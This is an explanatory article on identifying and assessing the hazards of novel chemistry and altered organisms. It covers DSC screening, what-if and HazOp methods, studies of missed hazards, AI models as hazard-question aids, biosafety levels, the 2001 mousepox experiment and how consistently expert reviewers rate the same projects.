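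The White House missed its deadline, as Reason (2025) reported that September. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) finally appeared in July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sets up a review for proposals that might qualify:

1. The PI states in writing whether the proposal meets the definition or could do so.
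2. If it might, the PI and a review group at the institution weigh its risks and benefits before applying for money. The group needs at least five experts with no conflict of interest.
3. The funding agency checks the PI's statement for every proposal it is considering.
4. For proposals that might qualify, the PI and the institution's group prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. A single independent federal body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.

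The federal body may also audit up to 25 percent of the "no" statements each year. A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work that arises unexpectedly can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. This gives PIs a strong reason to declare anything doubtful, but it may overwhelm the reviewers or drive researchers out of the field.

Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new one focuses on the possible consequences of the research. This approach can cover newly created organisms, which won't be on a list. However, a list is easy to check, while people may disagree about possible consequences. The U.S. Government tries to reduce this disagreement by excluding results that experts would consider possible but highly unlikely.

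Some scientists doubt that this is clear enough. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy would discourage all infectious disease research. Huxiu also reported that about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

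The policy closes part of the gap that the Boston University case exposed. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must now check all their life-science research, whoever pays for it, and report any potentially dangerous gain-of-function work once a year. But the prohibition applies only to federal funding, and the U.S. Government says stopping work funded by other sources would require new legislation.

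The deadline for agencies to issue detailed guidance is unclear, because one passage sets it at 17 November 2026 and another at 16 January 2027. Institutions have until the January date to set up their review groups. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the paused projects would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. The government will lift the suspension once the agencies have issued their guidance and the federal review body is in place.

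## Finding the hazards of a chemistry experiment no one has run

Someone has to find an experiment's hazards before reviewers can judge them. A chemist planning a new reaction starts with facts about the substances, because a team that doesn't know a by-product can explode has little reason to ask what happens when someone heats it. The chemist then goes through the procedure looking for ways it could fail. The American Chemical Society offers job hazard analysis, what-if analysis and HazOp for this second step.

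### What to look up

Chemists usually develop a procedure from published papers, but Stuart (2023) points out in *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments* that these papers describe the risks poorly. The safety data sheet that comes with a purchased chemical describes that product, not the reaction the chemist will use it in. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2025) criticised standard sheets for lacking process information and oversimplifying reactive hazards.

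A compound that nobody has made has no data sheet, so the chemist looks up the most similar known compounds and any accidents or near misses involving them. They also check the structure for groups of atoms that often make a compound unstable, such as nitro groups, azides and peroxides. The search should cover the starting materials, the intended product and any by-product that could plausibly form.

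*Scalable Synthesis of a Masked Thiophenol*, a 2026 paper on making part of a cancer drug candidate, shows why a search for hazards should include by-products. Its chemists suspected that one of their compounds was hazardous because it contained nitro groups. Tests raised some concern about that compound but much more about 3,5-dinitrobenzoic acid, which could form if the compound broke down.

### Testing a few milligrams

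The usual first test is differential scanning calorimetry (DSC). The instrument slowly heats a few milligrams of a compound and records how much heat it gives off and at what temperature. Chemists can then estimate whether a blow might set the compound off, using a formula that the Japanese researcher Yoshida developed:

Score = log₁₀(Q) − 0.72 × log₁₀(T − 25) − 0.98

Q is the energy released in calories per gram, and T is the temperature in degrees Celsius at which the decomposition begins. A positive score means the compound may be sensitive to impact. The drug company Pfizer uses a more cautious version that replaces 0.72 with 0.54 and sets T to the temperature at which heat release is first detected. For a compound that releases 300 calories per gram from 200 °C, Yoshida's formula gives −0.12 and Pfizer's gives at least +0.29. A similar formula estimates whether an explosion would spread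 through the material.

The suspect compound in *Scalable Synthesis of a Masked Thiophenol as an Air-Stable, Odorless Intermediate* passed Yoshida's impact screen, but Pfizer's version flagged it. The dinitrobenzoic acid failed Yoshida's impact screen, and both versions flagged it as a possible self-propagating explosive. These results supported the chemists' plan to keep dinitrobenzoates out of the process. When two screens give different results for a compound nobody has handled, it is safer to rely on the more cautious one until someone tests the compound directly.

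DSC can also indicate how well data on one compound predict the hazards of a related one. *Photochemically Mediated Ring Expansion of Indoles and Pyrroles with Chlorodiazirines* reports tests on seven closely related compounds. All began to decompose between 50 and 62 °C, but the energy they released varied by nearly 50 kilojoules per mole. Data on one compound would have given a fair estimate of the temperature at which another becomes dangerous, but a much rougher estimate of how violently it decomposes.

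The container also affects the result. The chemists used sealed, high-pressure crucibles and measured about 30 kilojoules per mole more heat than an earlier test in a pan with a pierced lid. An open pan can let material escape before it has released all its heat, which makes the compound look safer than it is. Scientific Update, a chemistry training company, commented on a paper by Green, Wheelhouse and colleagues (2020) about using DSC for new chemistry. It warned that laboratories lack a uniform DSC method and that people without the right expertise sometimes draw "wrong and possibly dangerous conclusions".

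When there is enough material, chemists can use other instruments to measure different properties. *Thermal Risk Evaluation of the Fluorobenzotriazolone Nitration Process* used DSC to check thermal stability and a reaction calorimeter to measure the heat of the intended reaction. It then used an accelerating rate calorimeter to test whether the resulting mixtures might decompose. An accelerating rate calorimeter lets almost no heat escape from the sample, much as a large vessel would, and often detects decomposition at a lower temperature than DSC does.

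The formulas only predict sensitivity to impact. Laboratories measure it by dropping a weight on the material, and they test sensitivity to friction on a separate machine. According to an abstract from the Canadian Explosives Research Laboratory in *Abstracts of the 2025 51st Annual NATAS Conference*, these machines are used under the United Nations test manual to decide whether a material is too dangerous to transport "in the form tested". A pass therefore doesn't cover the same material in another form. The Texas Tech students had similarly applied a result from small wet samples too broadly. AIChE notes that people often use the term "shock sensitive" without understanding it, so a record of the test, the sample and the result is more useful than the label.

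Formal classification may require far more material than a research group should make. Han Xia of the drug company Eli Lilly writes in *Abstracts of the 2024 50th Annual NATAS Conference* that the company must ship at least 1.5 kilograms to a UN test range. Lilly was developing a screening method that needs about 1 gram. A group with no material to test yet can make a very small first batch and handle it as if it were explosive.

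### Job hazard analysis

In a job hazard analysis, the people who will do the work list its steps, the hazards of each step and the controls for each hazard. They start by reviewing past accidents and near misses in similar work. Someone then performs the task while a colleague writes down the steps. For a new reaction, this should be a dry run without the real chemicals.

For each step, the group asks where harm could occur, who could be hurt, what would set it off, what would result and what might make it worse, such as fatigue. They rate the risk, choose controls and show the table to the rest of the research group in case a step is missing. The PI or laboratory supervisor adds comments, then both they and the worker sign it.

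The American Chemical Society gives the example of neutralising 350 millilitres of an acidic solution. The worker moves the solution to a beaker, filling no more than a third of it, cools it in ice, slowly adds sodium hydroxide and transfers the result to a waste container. The main hazard when adding the sodium hydroxide is heat. The worker must pause if the temperature approaches 90 °C, and must close the hood, leave the room and call the supervisor if the heat gets out of control.

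Most importantly, the supervisor asks in the comments under the table whether the solution needs neutralising at all, because it contains zinc sulfate, which harms aquatic life, so it can't go down the drain even if neutralised. Going through a job step by step makes it easy to assume the job is necessary.

Job hazard analysis suits work that is new to a laboratory or a student, and tasks in which one simple mistake could seriously injure someone. The finished table is also easy to turn into a written procedure. But because the analysis follows the planned steps, it misses the hazards of any step the writer leaves out, and it doesn't prompt anyone to consider a wrong quantity or two steps done in the wrong order.

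### What-if analysis

What-if analysis concentrates on departures from the plan. One or two people can do it for a simple experiment, but a larger team is better for a complex one:

1. Set the scope. Decide which equipment and shared supplies to include, and whether to cover cleaning and maintenance.
2. Gather the properties of the chemicals, the pressures, flow rates and run times, and a detailed drawing of the apparatus.
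3. Assemble people who know the procedure and similar equipment, and include a newcomer, who may notice what the others take for granted.
4. Go through the procedure step by step and the apparatus part by part, asking what could go wrong.
5. Record each answer, its likelihood, its consequences and a recommendation. If the risk is acceptable, write "no action".
6. Give every action an owner and a date.

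The drawing can affect which questions people ask. The society compares a schematic of a solvent-drying apparatus with a picture of a rotary evaporator, a device that removes solvent under vacuum. The picture shows the water hoses, so a reader is more likely to ask what happens if one comes loose, which could flood several floors.

Some questions belong in almost every analysis. The society tells teams to assume that even well-trained people will make mistakes, such as opening valves in the wrong order or mixing the wrong materials. Teams should ask what happens if the power fails, and what happens if it comes back on while nobody is watching. They should also consider broken glassware, failed cooling and excess pressure, and ask what would protect people if the other controls failed.

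The leader should keep the team from designing solutions during the meeting, because long arguments about one problem leave less time to find others. It helps to agree beforehand which dangers need an engineering control. The society quotes Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist from the petrochemical industry, who said that competent and willing people sometimes forget, and that more training doesn't change this.

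Virginia Tech's *Flammable Liquid “What-If” Example* reproduces two of the society's completed tables. The table for a toxic gas treats a leak with the hood open 18 inches differently from the same leak with the hood open 30 inches and someone standing in front of it. Someone who asked only "what if the gas leaks?" would have missed this difference.

Five of the recommendations in the other table, for heating a flammable liquid on a hotplate, are to review "all possible reactions and outcomes", which limits the table's usefulness for new chemistry. A chemist can look these up for a familiar reaction, but if the reaction is new, the team has found a gap in its knowledge that only more research or a test can fill.

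What-if analysis suits a first experiment and needs little training. However, its results depend heavily on who takes part, and users have to divide a complex apparatus into sections.

### HazOp and Lab-HIRA

HazOp's guide words make the questions more systematic. According to *Applying a semi-quantitative risk assessment on petroleum production unit*, the British company Imperial Chemical Industries created the method in the 1970s, and it became standard after an explosion at a UK chemical plant killed 28 people. The safety specialist David Leggett made a version for laboratories with 13 variables and seven guide words, part of which looks like this:

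| Variable | More | Less | No | As well as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Higher temperature | Lower temperature | | |
| Quantity | Too much added | Too little added | None added | Additional chemical |
| Reaction | Fast or runaway reaction | Slower reaction | No reaction | Unexpected reaction |
| Stirring | Too fast | Too slow | No mixing | |

For each combination that makes sense, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what protection exists. The grid makes people consider dull possibilities, such as "less stirring", that they might skip in open discussion. But its coverage depends on the person who fills it in. Leggett left the cell for "part of" and temperature empty, although it could lead the team to ask whether one part of a flask might overheat. The hotplate table lists that as a danger when stirring stops.

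A full HazOp takes a lot of time and needs a settled design and detailed documents, including an operating manual for batch work. It suits a complex apparatus that a laboratory will use repeatedly. For a first run, a team can apply the HazOp guide words to the few variables that matter most and add the results to its what-if table.

HazOp also focuses more on the process than on the people near it. In *HAZOP Methodology Based on the Health, Safety, and Environment Engineering*, Choi and Byeon (2020) argue that the ordinary method does not consider design for operator safety. Leggett's grid partly addresses this by treating protective equipment as a variable, so the team asks about a missing respirator or the wrong gloves.

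In 2012, Leggett combined these tools in a method for research chemistry that he called Lab-HIRA, short for hazard identification and risk analysis. The chemist first does a chemical hazard review, collecting data on every substance. If the work needs closer study, the chemist goes through the written synthesis line by line with what-if questions, HazOp guide words or both. This fits research well because the experimental procedure provides the structure.

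The American Chemical Society reprints parts of Leggett's analysis of the Wolff-Kishner reaction, which removes an oxygen atom from a ketone using hydrazine, a highly toxic liquid, at about 200 °C. One danger is a runaway, in which heat speeds up the reaction and the faster reaction releases more heat. Using the prompt "more reaction", Leggett asked what happens if the hydrazine goes in too quickly. He recommended running a small trial to find out and fitting a restrictor to the supply line. For several other failures, the only safeguard was the chemist's regular checks on the reaction, so Leggett advised against running it overnight.

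The tables also contain questionable entries. Leggett had no toxicity data for the ketone and wrote that the chemist should assume it was toxic if swallowed, but he gave exposure to it the same severity score as exposure to a solvent of known low toxicity. One row about heat names sodium hydroxide, but the step uses potassium hydroxide. A second reader could have caught either problem.

### A worked example

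The numbers in this example are invented. A student wants to combine compounds A and B to make something new. Similar reactions release about 150 kilojoules of heat per mole, give off some gas, and leave an unidentified by-product. The student plans to use 20 millimoles of each compound in 30 grams of solution at 20 °C, adding B drop by drop. The solvent boils at 66 °C.

The student first calculates how hot the mixture would get if all the heat stayed in it. The reaction would release 3,000 joules, and each of the 30 grams of solution needs about 2 joules to warm by one degree, so the temperature would rise by about 3,000 ÷ (30 × 2) = 50 °C. If all of B went in at once without cooling, the mixture could reach the solvent's boiling point. Chemical Engineering's *Avoiding over pressurization in synthesis reactions* gives the rule of thumb that a reaction's rate doubles with every 10 °C, so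 a mixture 50 °C hotter would react about 32 times as fast.

Using a tenth of everything would cut the heat to 300 joules, but the temperature would still rise by 50 °C because there would be only a tenth as much liquid to absorb the heat. Extra solvent would reduce the rise to about 17 °C, with 2 millimoles of each compound in 9 grams of solution.

The student, the PI, a chemist from another group and a new student then fill in the table:

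| What if? | What would happen? | Likelihood and severity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of B goes in at once | The planned mixture boils over | Possible; severe | Use 2 millimoles in 9 grams of solution, cool it, and add B with a syringe pump |
| The reaction is slow to start | B builds up, then reacts all at once | Possible; severe | Put a thermometer in the liquid; add a twentieth of B and wait for the temperature to rise and fall |
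| The stirrer stops | B collects in one place and reacts suddenly when stirring resumes | Possible; severe | Stop the pump, keep the flask cold and ask the PI before restarting the stirrer |
| Gas forms faster than expected | A closed flask bursts | Possible; severe | Keep a vent open and work behind a shield in the hood |
| The power fails | The pump, stirrer and hood stop, and gas enters the room | Unlikely; severe | Close the hood and leave; use a pump that can't restart by itself |
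| The by-product is toxic | The student inhales it while opening or cleaning the flask | Unknown; assume severe | Treat it as toxic and do the cleaning in the hood too |
| The by-product is unstable | It explodes when the student evaporates the solvent | Unknown; assume severe | Dry only a few milligrams, without heat and behind a shield, for a sealed DSC test; keep the rest in solution |
| Leftover B reacts in the waste bottle | Gas bursts the bottle | Possible; severe | Use a vented cap and keep the bottle in the hood |

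The new student asked about the waste bottle, which the others had considered outside the experiment. Nobody could estimate how likely the by-product was to be toxic or unstable, so the team chose controls that didn't depend on an estimate. As a result, the first run will produce enough unpurified material for a test, and the team will use the result to decide whether to isolate the product.

The table is still incomplete. For example, nobody asked whether a trace of metal in A could make the by-product decompose at a lower temperature. Applying the HazOp guide word "as well as" to the composition of A might have prompted that question.

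### How many hazards teams miss

All these methods find only the hazards somebody thinks to ask about. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, measured how much this matters in a clinic service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Two teams of five, matched by profession, analysed the service on the same day from the same diagram of its tasks. One team found 61 risks in two hours of structured what-if analysis. The other found 72 in six hours of failure mode and effects analysis, in which the team considers how each step could fail.

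Only 17 of the what-if team's 61 risks fully matched a risk on the failure-mode team's list, and another 11 partly matched. The failure-mode team gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the hazards it wanted to analyse further. The what-if team had partly identified five of these 12 and missed the other seven.

The researchers used the overlap between the two teams' lists to estimate how many risks existed, much as biologists estimate a fish population by catching fish twice and counting how many were caught both times. If one list has *a* items, the other has *b* and they share *c*, the estimate is (a + 1)(b + 1) ÷ (c + 1) − 1. Counting each partial match as half, they estimated about 190 risks. The two teams had found about 110 between them, so by this estimate both teams missed roughly 80.

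That estimate is uncertain because the formula assumes that the teams searched independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. The estimate would be too low if both teams noticed the same obvious risks, and too high if their methods led them to different kinds of risk. The teams also had different members and amounts of time, so the comparison can't show how much of the disagreement came from the methods.

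Other evidence from the clinics also suggests that both lists were incomplete. Earlier accident investigations had identified communication with other health services as a major problem, but both teams largely missed it. Neither team mentioned needle safety, although the clinics took blood samples. Potts and colleagues also describe an earlier test by Shebl and colleagues in which two groups used failure mode and effects analysis on the same process. Only a few risks appeared on both groups' lists, and the groups rated their severity differently.

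Guide words may cover a chemical reaction better than a clinic, because a reaction involves fewer people and more measurable variables. But the clinic teams knew their service well, and nobody knows a reaction that well before it has been run. The clinic results are a good reason to doubt that one meeting will find every hazard.

Guide words help most within the scope a team has chosen. Both clinic teams worked from a diagram of tasks under the service's own control, so a more careful search of the same diagram would probably still have missed the problems between services. One team did bring up the issue of patients' understanding of their treatment, but set it aside because it didn't fit the structure of the method. A team can reduce this problem by writing down every issue that seems out of scope and returning to the list at the end.

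A team can use incident databases to find hazards outside its own experience. The society's examples include pressurised containers that explode after everyone has left the room, which is a reason to wear eye protection even in an empty laboratory. Universities contribute less to these databases than they could. Fukuoka and Furusho (2022), in *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories*, found that universities had no common way of investigating accidents and did not share the lessons. No database can contain an accident with a compound that nobody has made, so the useful searches are for related compounds, the compound's reactive groups and the operations involved.

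An outside reviewer who reads 15 good answers in a finished table may not notice that a sixteenth question is missing. It is better for two people to write their own lists before they meet. If one lists 12 hazards, the other lists 10, and four appear on both lists, the formula above gives an estimate of about 28 hazards in total, of which they have found 18. Such short lists give only a rough estimate, but a small overlap is a sign that the team should keep looking.

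### Language models as an extra source of questions

AI language models can produce what-if questions in seconds. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, researchers asked product safety professionals to judge ChatGPT's risk assessments of six consumer products. ChatGPT did better at open-ended tasks such as brainstorming possible failures and ways to reduce risks, but some of its results contained errors and inconsistencies.

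In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) showed AI models pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, fume hood and sink, and asked them to identify unsafe conditions, predict the danger and plan a safe response. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 76 percent and people scored 92 percent. On open-ended questions, GPT-5.2 scored 54 percent, Google's Gemini-3-Pro scored 53 percent and people scored 87 percent. In scenes with moderate or high risk, GPT-5.2 judged the level of danger correctly 67 percent of the time.

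Answering without options is closer to real hazard identification, because a new experiment doesn't come with a list of possible dangers. Stronger models have appeared since this test in March 2026, so the gap may now be smaller. The test also required models to interpret images, and they might do better with a written procedure. But the test covered hazards that existing safety rules already describe, and those of unfamiliar chemistry could be harder to identify.

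Language models have had particular trouble with combinations of hazards. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five older models readings from several safety sensors. The models recognised when one reading crossed its limit at least 97.5 percent of the time, but they almost never gave a precautionary warning when several readings rose together and each stayed below its limit. Iqbal judged that these cases deserved a warning, and some safety officers might disagree. The result still matters for new experiments, in which two conditions that are acceptable separately may be dangerous together.

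The choice of model matters too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) compared models from five companies on a formal hazard analysis of engineered systems, and their thoroughness differed more than threefold. In a separate analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 examined the analysis software itself and linked all 156 potentially unsafe actions to a hazard and a safety requirement. But the software creates a space for each action and a matching requirement, so full coverage doesn't mean that the model found every hazard. The model cited no source for 38 of the 156 requirements, following its instructions to leave the source out when it had none it could verify.

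A team can use a model safely by writing its own list of hazards first and then asking the model for additional questions. A poor suggestion takes a few minutes to check. The team should not cross a hazard off its list because a model predicts it is unlikely, since nobody has measured how often models are right about reactions that have never been run.

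## Assessing a new or altered organism

A chemist can heat a few milligrams of a new compound to measure how much energy it releases, but biologists have no comparably quick test of whether a new organism will make people ill. They usually start from its closest known relative and ask what might be different. The standard US reference is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and NIH. The first edition came out in 1984 and the sixth in 2020.

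The manual is advisory, although CDC acknowledges that some people treat it as a regulation. It relies on "protocol-driven risk assessment" because no single document could list every combination of risks and precautions. Michigan State University tells its researchers that nobody polices compliance with the manual and that the recommended practices may not suit every institution's work or tolerance for risk.

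### The six steps in the US manual

Stony Brook University gives the sixth edition's steps in this order:

1. Identify the hazards of the agent, meaning the organism or infectious material. These include how easily it infects people, how ill it makes them, how it spreads, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists.
2. Identify the hazards of the procedures, such as work with needles, animals or concentrated cultures.
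3. Choose a biosafety level and any extra precautions.
4. Review these choices with a biosafety professional, an expert on the subject and the institutional biosafety committee.
5. Check that the staff are competent and the safety equipment works.
6. Revisit the assessment regularly and change the precautions if necessary.

Assessment of a known organism begins with its risk group, a rating from 1 (no disease in healthy adults) to 4 (serious or lethal disease, usually with no treatment). An organism that nobody has studied has no rating. According to *Biological Risk Assessment*, the corresponding chapter of the 2009 fifth edition, a lack of reported laboratory infections does not show that the risk is low. The number of reports depends partly on how many people work with the organism.

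Negative experiments can also mislead. The bacterium that causes Q fever has infected many laboratory workers, and inhaling an estimated ten particles is enough to cause infection. But infected laboratory animals rarely pass it to others in the same cage, so an assessor who relied on a cage experiment would have badly underestimated the danger to people.

The assessor must also be sure which organism the sample contains. ABSA International, the main association of biosafety professionals, notes in its *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) that the manual's sixth edition warns of automated instruments misidentifying several dangerous bacteria. Some laboratory workers caught brucellosis because someone had misclassified the sample.

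The second step matters because technique can greatly change a person's exposure. A sonic homogenizer, which breaks up cells with sound, produces about 200 times as much aerosol (fine airborne droplets) when a hurried worker runs it with maximum aeration as when a careful worker uses minimum aeration. Stony Brook University reports that investigators suspect aerosols in up to 80 percent of laboratory infections. They reached that figure largely by elimination, since needle injuries, splashes and other noticeable routes account for less than 20 percent of reported infections, and most reports lack enough information to identify a route.

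The order of the steps varies between institutions. Berkeley Lab uses a five-step version in which the review comes after the check on staff and equipment. This order suits unfamiliar work better because reviewers can then consider whether these particular staff can carry out the written precautions.

### Biosafety levels

A biosafety level is a package of practices, equipment and building features. Each level includes the requirements of the one below it. ABSA International summarises the four levels roughly as follows:

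| Level | Organisms | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-characterised organisms not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Gloves, handwashing, decontamination of surfaces and waste |
| 2 | Organisms that cause human disease and pose a moderate risk | Limited access; a biosafety cabinet (a ventilated enclosure with filtered air) for work that may splash or create aerosols |
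| 3 | Organisms that may cause serious or lethal disease when someone inhales them | A cabinet for all work with infectious material; two sets of self-closing doors; air that flows into the laboratory |
| 4 | Organisms that often kill, can spread through the air and have no vaccine or treatment; also their relatives with an unknown risk of transmission | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, airlocks, a shower on leaving |

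Under the wording of levels 1 and 4, not knowing much about a new organism is a reason for more protection. Level 1 is for "well-characterized" organisms, so an altered organism does not qualify just because its parent is harmless. Level 4 explicitly covers unstudied relatives of the most dangerous organisms.

*Biological Risk Assessment* points out that unnecessary safeguards add expense and may lead people to bypass them. It still recommends considering extra safeguards while data are missing, and removing them later if the evidence allows. Evidence can also lead to stricter safeguards. For *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, a soil bacterium that causes a serious infection, the sixth edition moved most work with contaminated samples to level 3.

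### The World Health Organization's 2020 approach

In its *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* (2020), the World Health Organization (WHO) stopped automatically linking an organism's risk group to a biosafety level and asks laboratories to assess each activity. Many people had assumed that a group 3 organism always needed a level 3 laboratory, because both scales run from 1 to 4 and earlier WHO manuals described laboratories and organisms in matching categories.

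An assessor following the manual gathers information, evaluates the risks, plans and selects controls, and later reviews them. In WHO's *Risk assessment*, likelihood means the chance that someone is exposed or that the organism escapes, and consequence means how bad the result would be, including spread through the surrounding community. Every laboratory meets core requirements, such as good technique and trained staff, and adds heightened controls where the assessment shows they are needed.

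WHO made the change partly because the danger depends on what people do with an organism and how well they do it. A sealed culture of the tuberculosis bacterium exposes nobody, but breaking up a concentrated sample with sound can release the bacteria into the air. European law already made a similar distinction by marking certain group 3 organisms that do not normally infect people through the air. The other reason was cost, because a clinic that has to build a level 3 laboratory for a low-risk test may not offer the test. WHO wants precautions to match the actual risk so that more people have access to testing and research.

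The International Federation of Biosafety Associations recommended the manual to its members for similar reasons, saying it allows practices suited to each laboratory's situation. The US manual also rejects an automatic link between risk group and biosafety level, but keeps the four levels as its main framework.

The main objection is that WHO replaced a crude rule with one that is hard to apply consistently. Cena-Diez (2026), in *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment*, complains that the international guidelines agree on the principle but leave each institution to work out how to use it. As a result, many decisions are still based on the organism. An inspector can also check fixed levels without repeating the whole assessment, and a small laboratory with no biosafety specialist may make better decisions with a crude rule than with a sophisticated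 one.

Cena-Diez proposes fixing this with explicit thresholds. The assessor rates each procedure's exposure as low, moderate or high, based on the volume and concentration of the material and the aerosol created, then uses a table to find the level required for that exposure and the organism's risk group. Suppose a team grows 50 millilitres of a group 2 bacterium at ten million cells per millilitre. Spinning it in a sealed centrifuge is moderate exposure and requires level 2. Breaking up the same cells with sound is high exposure and requires "level 2+", which adds precautions such as double gloves and direct supervision at first. If an organism has no risk group, the assessor must stop and consult the biosafety committee.

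The thresholds make disagreements easier to locate, but Cena-Diez describes them as rules of thumb that still need testing. The method also counts volume, concentration and aerosols twice, once to determine the exposure rating and again among nine factors that can raise the level. The proposal matched existing recommendations in all six test cases, but this is weak support because Cena-Diez used those recommendations to build it.

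### Reasoning from the parent to the altered organism

An altered organism usually has a parent with a long record. George Washington University's *Assessing & Controlling Biological Material Risks* tells researchers to begin with the parent's risk, then consider the material they will actually handle and the physical hazards of the procedure. The assessor then asks what the alteration changes. For example, if it removes the organism's ability to reproduce, working with the altered version may require less protection than working with the parent, provided someone has confirmed the loss.

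*Biological Risk Assessment* recommends judging an altered organism on the same factors as the natural one, with particular attention to whether the change could make it more harmful or less responsive to treatment. It notes that the assessment may be incomplete because the information may not exist yet. It also reports that several research teams had seen "unanticipated enhanced virulence" in engineered organisms.

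The parent organism's record is not a reliable guide to the altered organism's hazards when the change affects something that made the parent manageable. The parent may have been manageable because a vaccine works against it, because it does not survive in air, or because it infects only one species. Its record does not directly show whether these protections remain after the alteration. Biologists often know what a gene does in one organism, but its effect can depend on the other genes present and on the host's response.

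The team can use the parent organism's record by listing each property that the planned containment relies on, then asking whether the alteration could change it and what evidence supports the answer. An intention to leave a property unchanged describes only the design, so it shouldn't count as evidence. If there is no evidence, the team can plan as though the property no longer provides protection until a test shows that it does.

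Organisms other than the parent may also be present. In one case, researchers injected mice with tumour cells they did not know carried a virus, and several laboratory workers became infected. An assessment of the tumour cells alone would have missed this hazard, so an assessment also needs to cover the materials used to make or grow a new organism.

### The 2001 mousepox experiment

The best-known failure of this kind of inference involved the mousepox virus. Mice are a serious agricultural pest in Australia, and according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, a group of Australian researchers altered the virus while looking for a way to control them. The researchers were not trying to defeat the vaccine, and they had good reason to expect that vaccinated mice and mice with inherited resistance would survive, since both normally withstand mousepox.

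Instead, the altered virus killed many of the mice. *Dual-use decision making* gives death rates of 100 percent for vaccinated mice and mice with no previous immunity, and 60 percent for genetically resistant mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result raised the fear that someone could make a human virus that escapes a vaccine.

Assessors would have learned little about the danger from a risk group, because the groups rate danger to people and mousepox is a disease of mice. The parent virus's record was also reassuring. Before the experiment, assessors could have listed vaccination and inherited resistance as the two things that normally limit the disease, and asked whether the alteration could weaken either one. They could also have asked what the team would do if a protected animal died, who would decide whether to continue, and whether a similar result in a related virus would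 endanger people.

These questions might not have led to the right prediction. They are easy to write with hindsight, and an expert might have answered "probably not" to the first one. They would still have been useful, because a team that takes the possibility seriously can make a wrong prediction much less damaging by first exposing a few vaccinated animals under stricter containment and agreeing beforehand whom to tell.

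The result might also help someone cause harm, which no containment could prevent. The researchers published it, and people argued about whether they should have. The Australian government leaned towards publication partly because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen. Before an experiment, while the team can still change it, assessors can ask whether the results would be safe to publish.

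### How consistently experts rate the same experiment

Because so much depends on judgement, it matters whether different experts would reach the same conclusion. Direct evidence on how biosafety committees choose containment is scarce. In the closest study, *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess the dual-use risk of four real student projects. Dual-use risk is the danger that someone misuses the research, which is a different question from how to contain an organism.

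The projects included a plan to protect crops with viruses spread by insects and another to make bacteria produce psilocybin, a psychoactive drug. Participants read a packet of four to eight pages and answered questions based on federal guidance. They then rated the overall risk from 1 to 5 and said which of eight measures the team should take, such as more training, better biosafety or stopping the project.

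Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project, and on two of the projects their ratings covered four of the five points. On average, two experts who assessed the same project agreed on about 60 percent of the recommendations, which is only slightly more than chance. The experts recommended about 2.4 of the eight measures per project, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree about 58 percent of the time, mostly on which measures to leave out.

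Greene and colleagues found no sign that experts' ratings varied less than students'. The students rated each project before and after answering structured questions, and their average rating barely changed.

When experts disagree about a project, committees could also disagree, depending on who sits on them. Two of the eight experts who assessed the insect project wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all experts share that view, a randomly chosen committee of five has a (1 − 2/8)⁵ = 24 percent chance of including no one who does. The same calculation gives 51 percent for the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop. A committee with no dissenter may become more confident as its members talk.

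These results probably exaggerate the disagreement in ordinary reviews. The participants worked alone and could not question the researchers, and Greene and colleagues deliberately chose borderline projects. Reviewers would presumably agree more about a harmless yeast or a lethal virus. But an organism with no record is likely to be a borderline case, so the study is more relevant to new than to routine work.

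Committees can reduce some of the variation with little effort. Greene and colleagues suggest that members write down their views in private and share them before any discussion, so that the first or most senior speaker does not sway the others. They also want reviewers to state on the form the specific harm they have in mind and how it would come about. Two people who both write "moderate risk" may be worried about different things.

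Institutions could also measure how often biosafety committees choose different containment for the same organism. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes a similar programme in England, which sends the same project to several research ethics committees and compares the minutes of their meetings. Cena-Diez plans a smaller test in which at least ten professionals from three or more institutions assess 10 to 15 scenarios. The target is a kappa score of 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a higher standard than agreeing on 60 percent of the answers.

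### Shared levels and local judgement

*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that NIH's 1976 guidelines required funded institutions to set up biosafety committees, and that CDC and NIH had established the four biosafety levels by 1979. A researcher who changes universities can expect "level 3" to mean much the same thing, and a committee with outside members already exists to hear about an unusual experiment. The chemical safety levels that the American Chemical Society describes have no comparable history, and at Texas Tech the biosafety committee took on the review of explosives.

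Chemists have better measurements than biologists, who may learn how harmful an altered virus is only by infecting animals. The shared biosafety levels standardise protection, but choosing a level still requires judgement. Under CDC's *Biological Risk Assessment Process*, each institution decides which risks are acceptable with its existing controls and which require additional ones. Two universities can therefore follow the same process, agree on the facts and still make different decisions.

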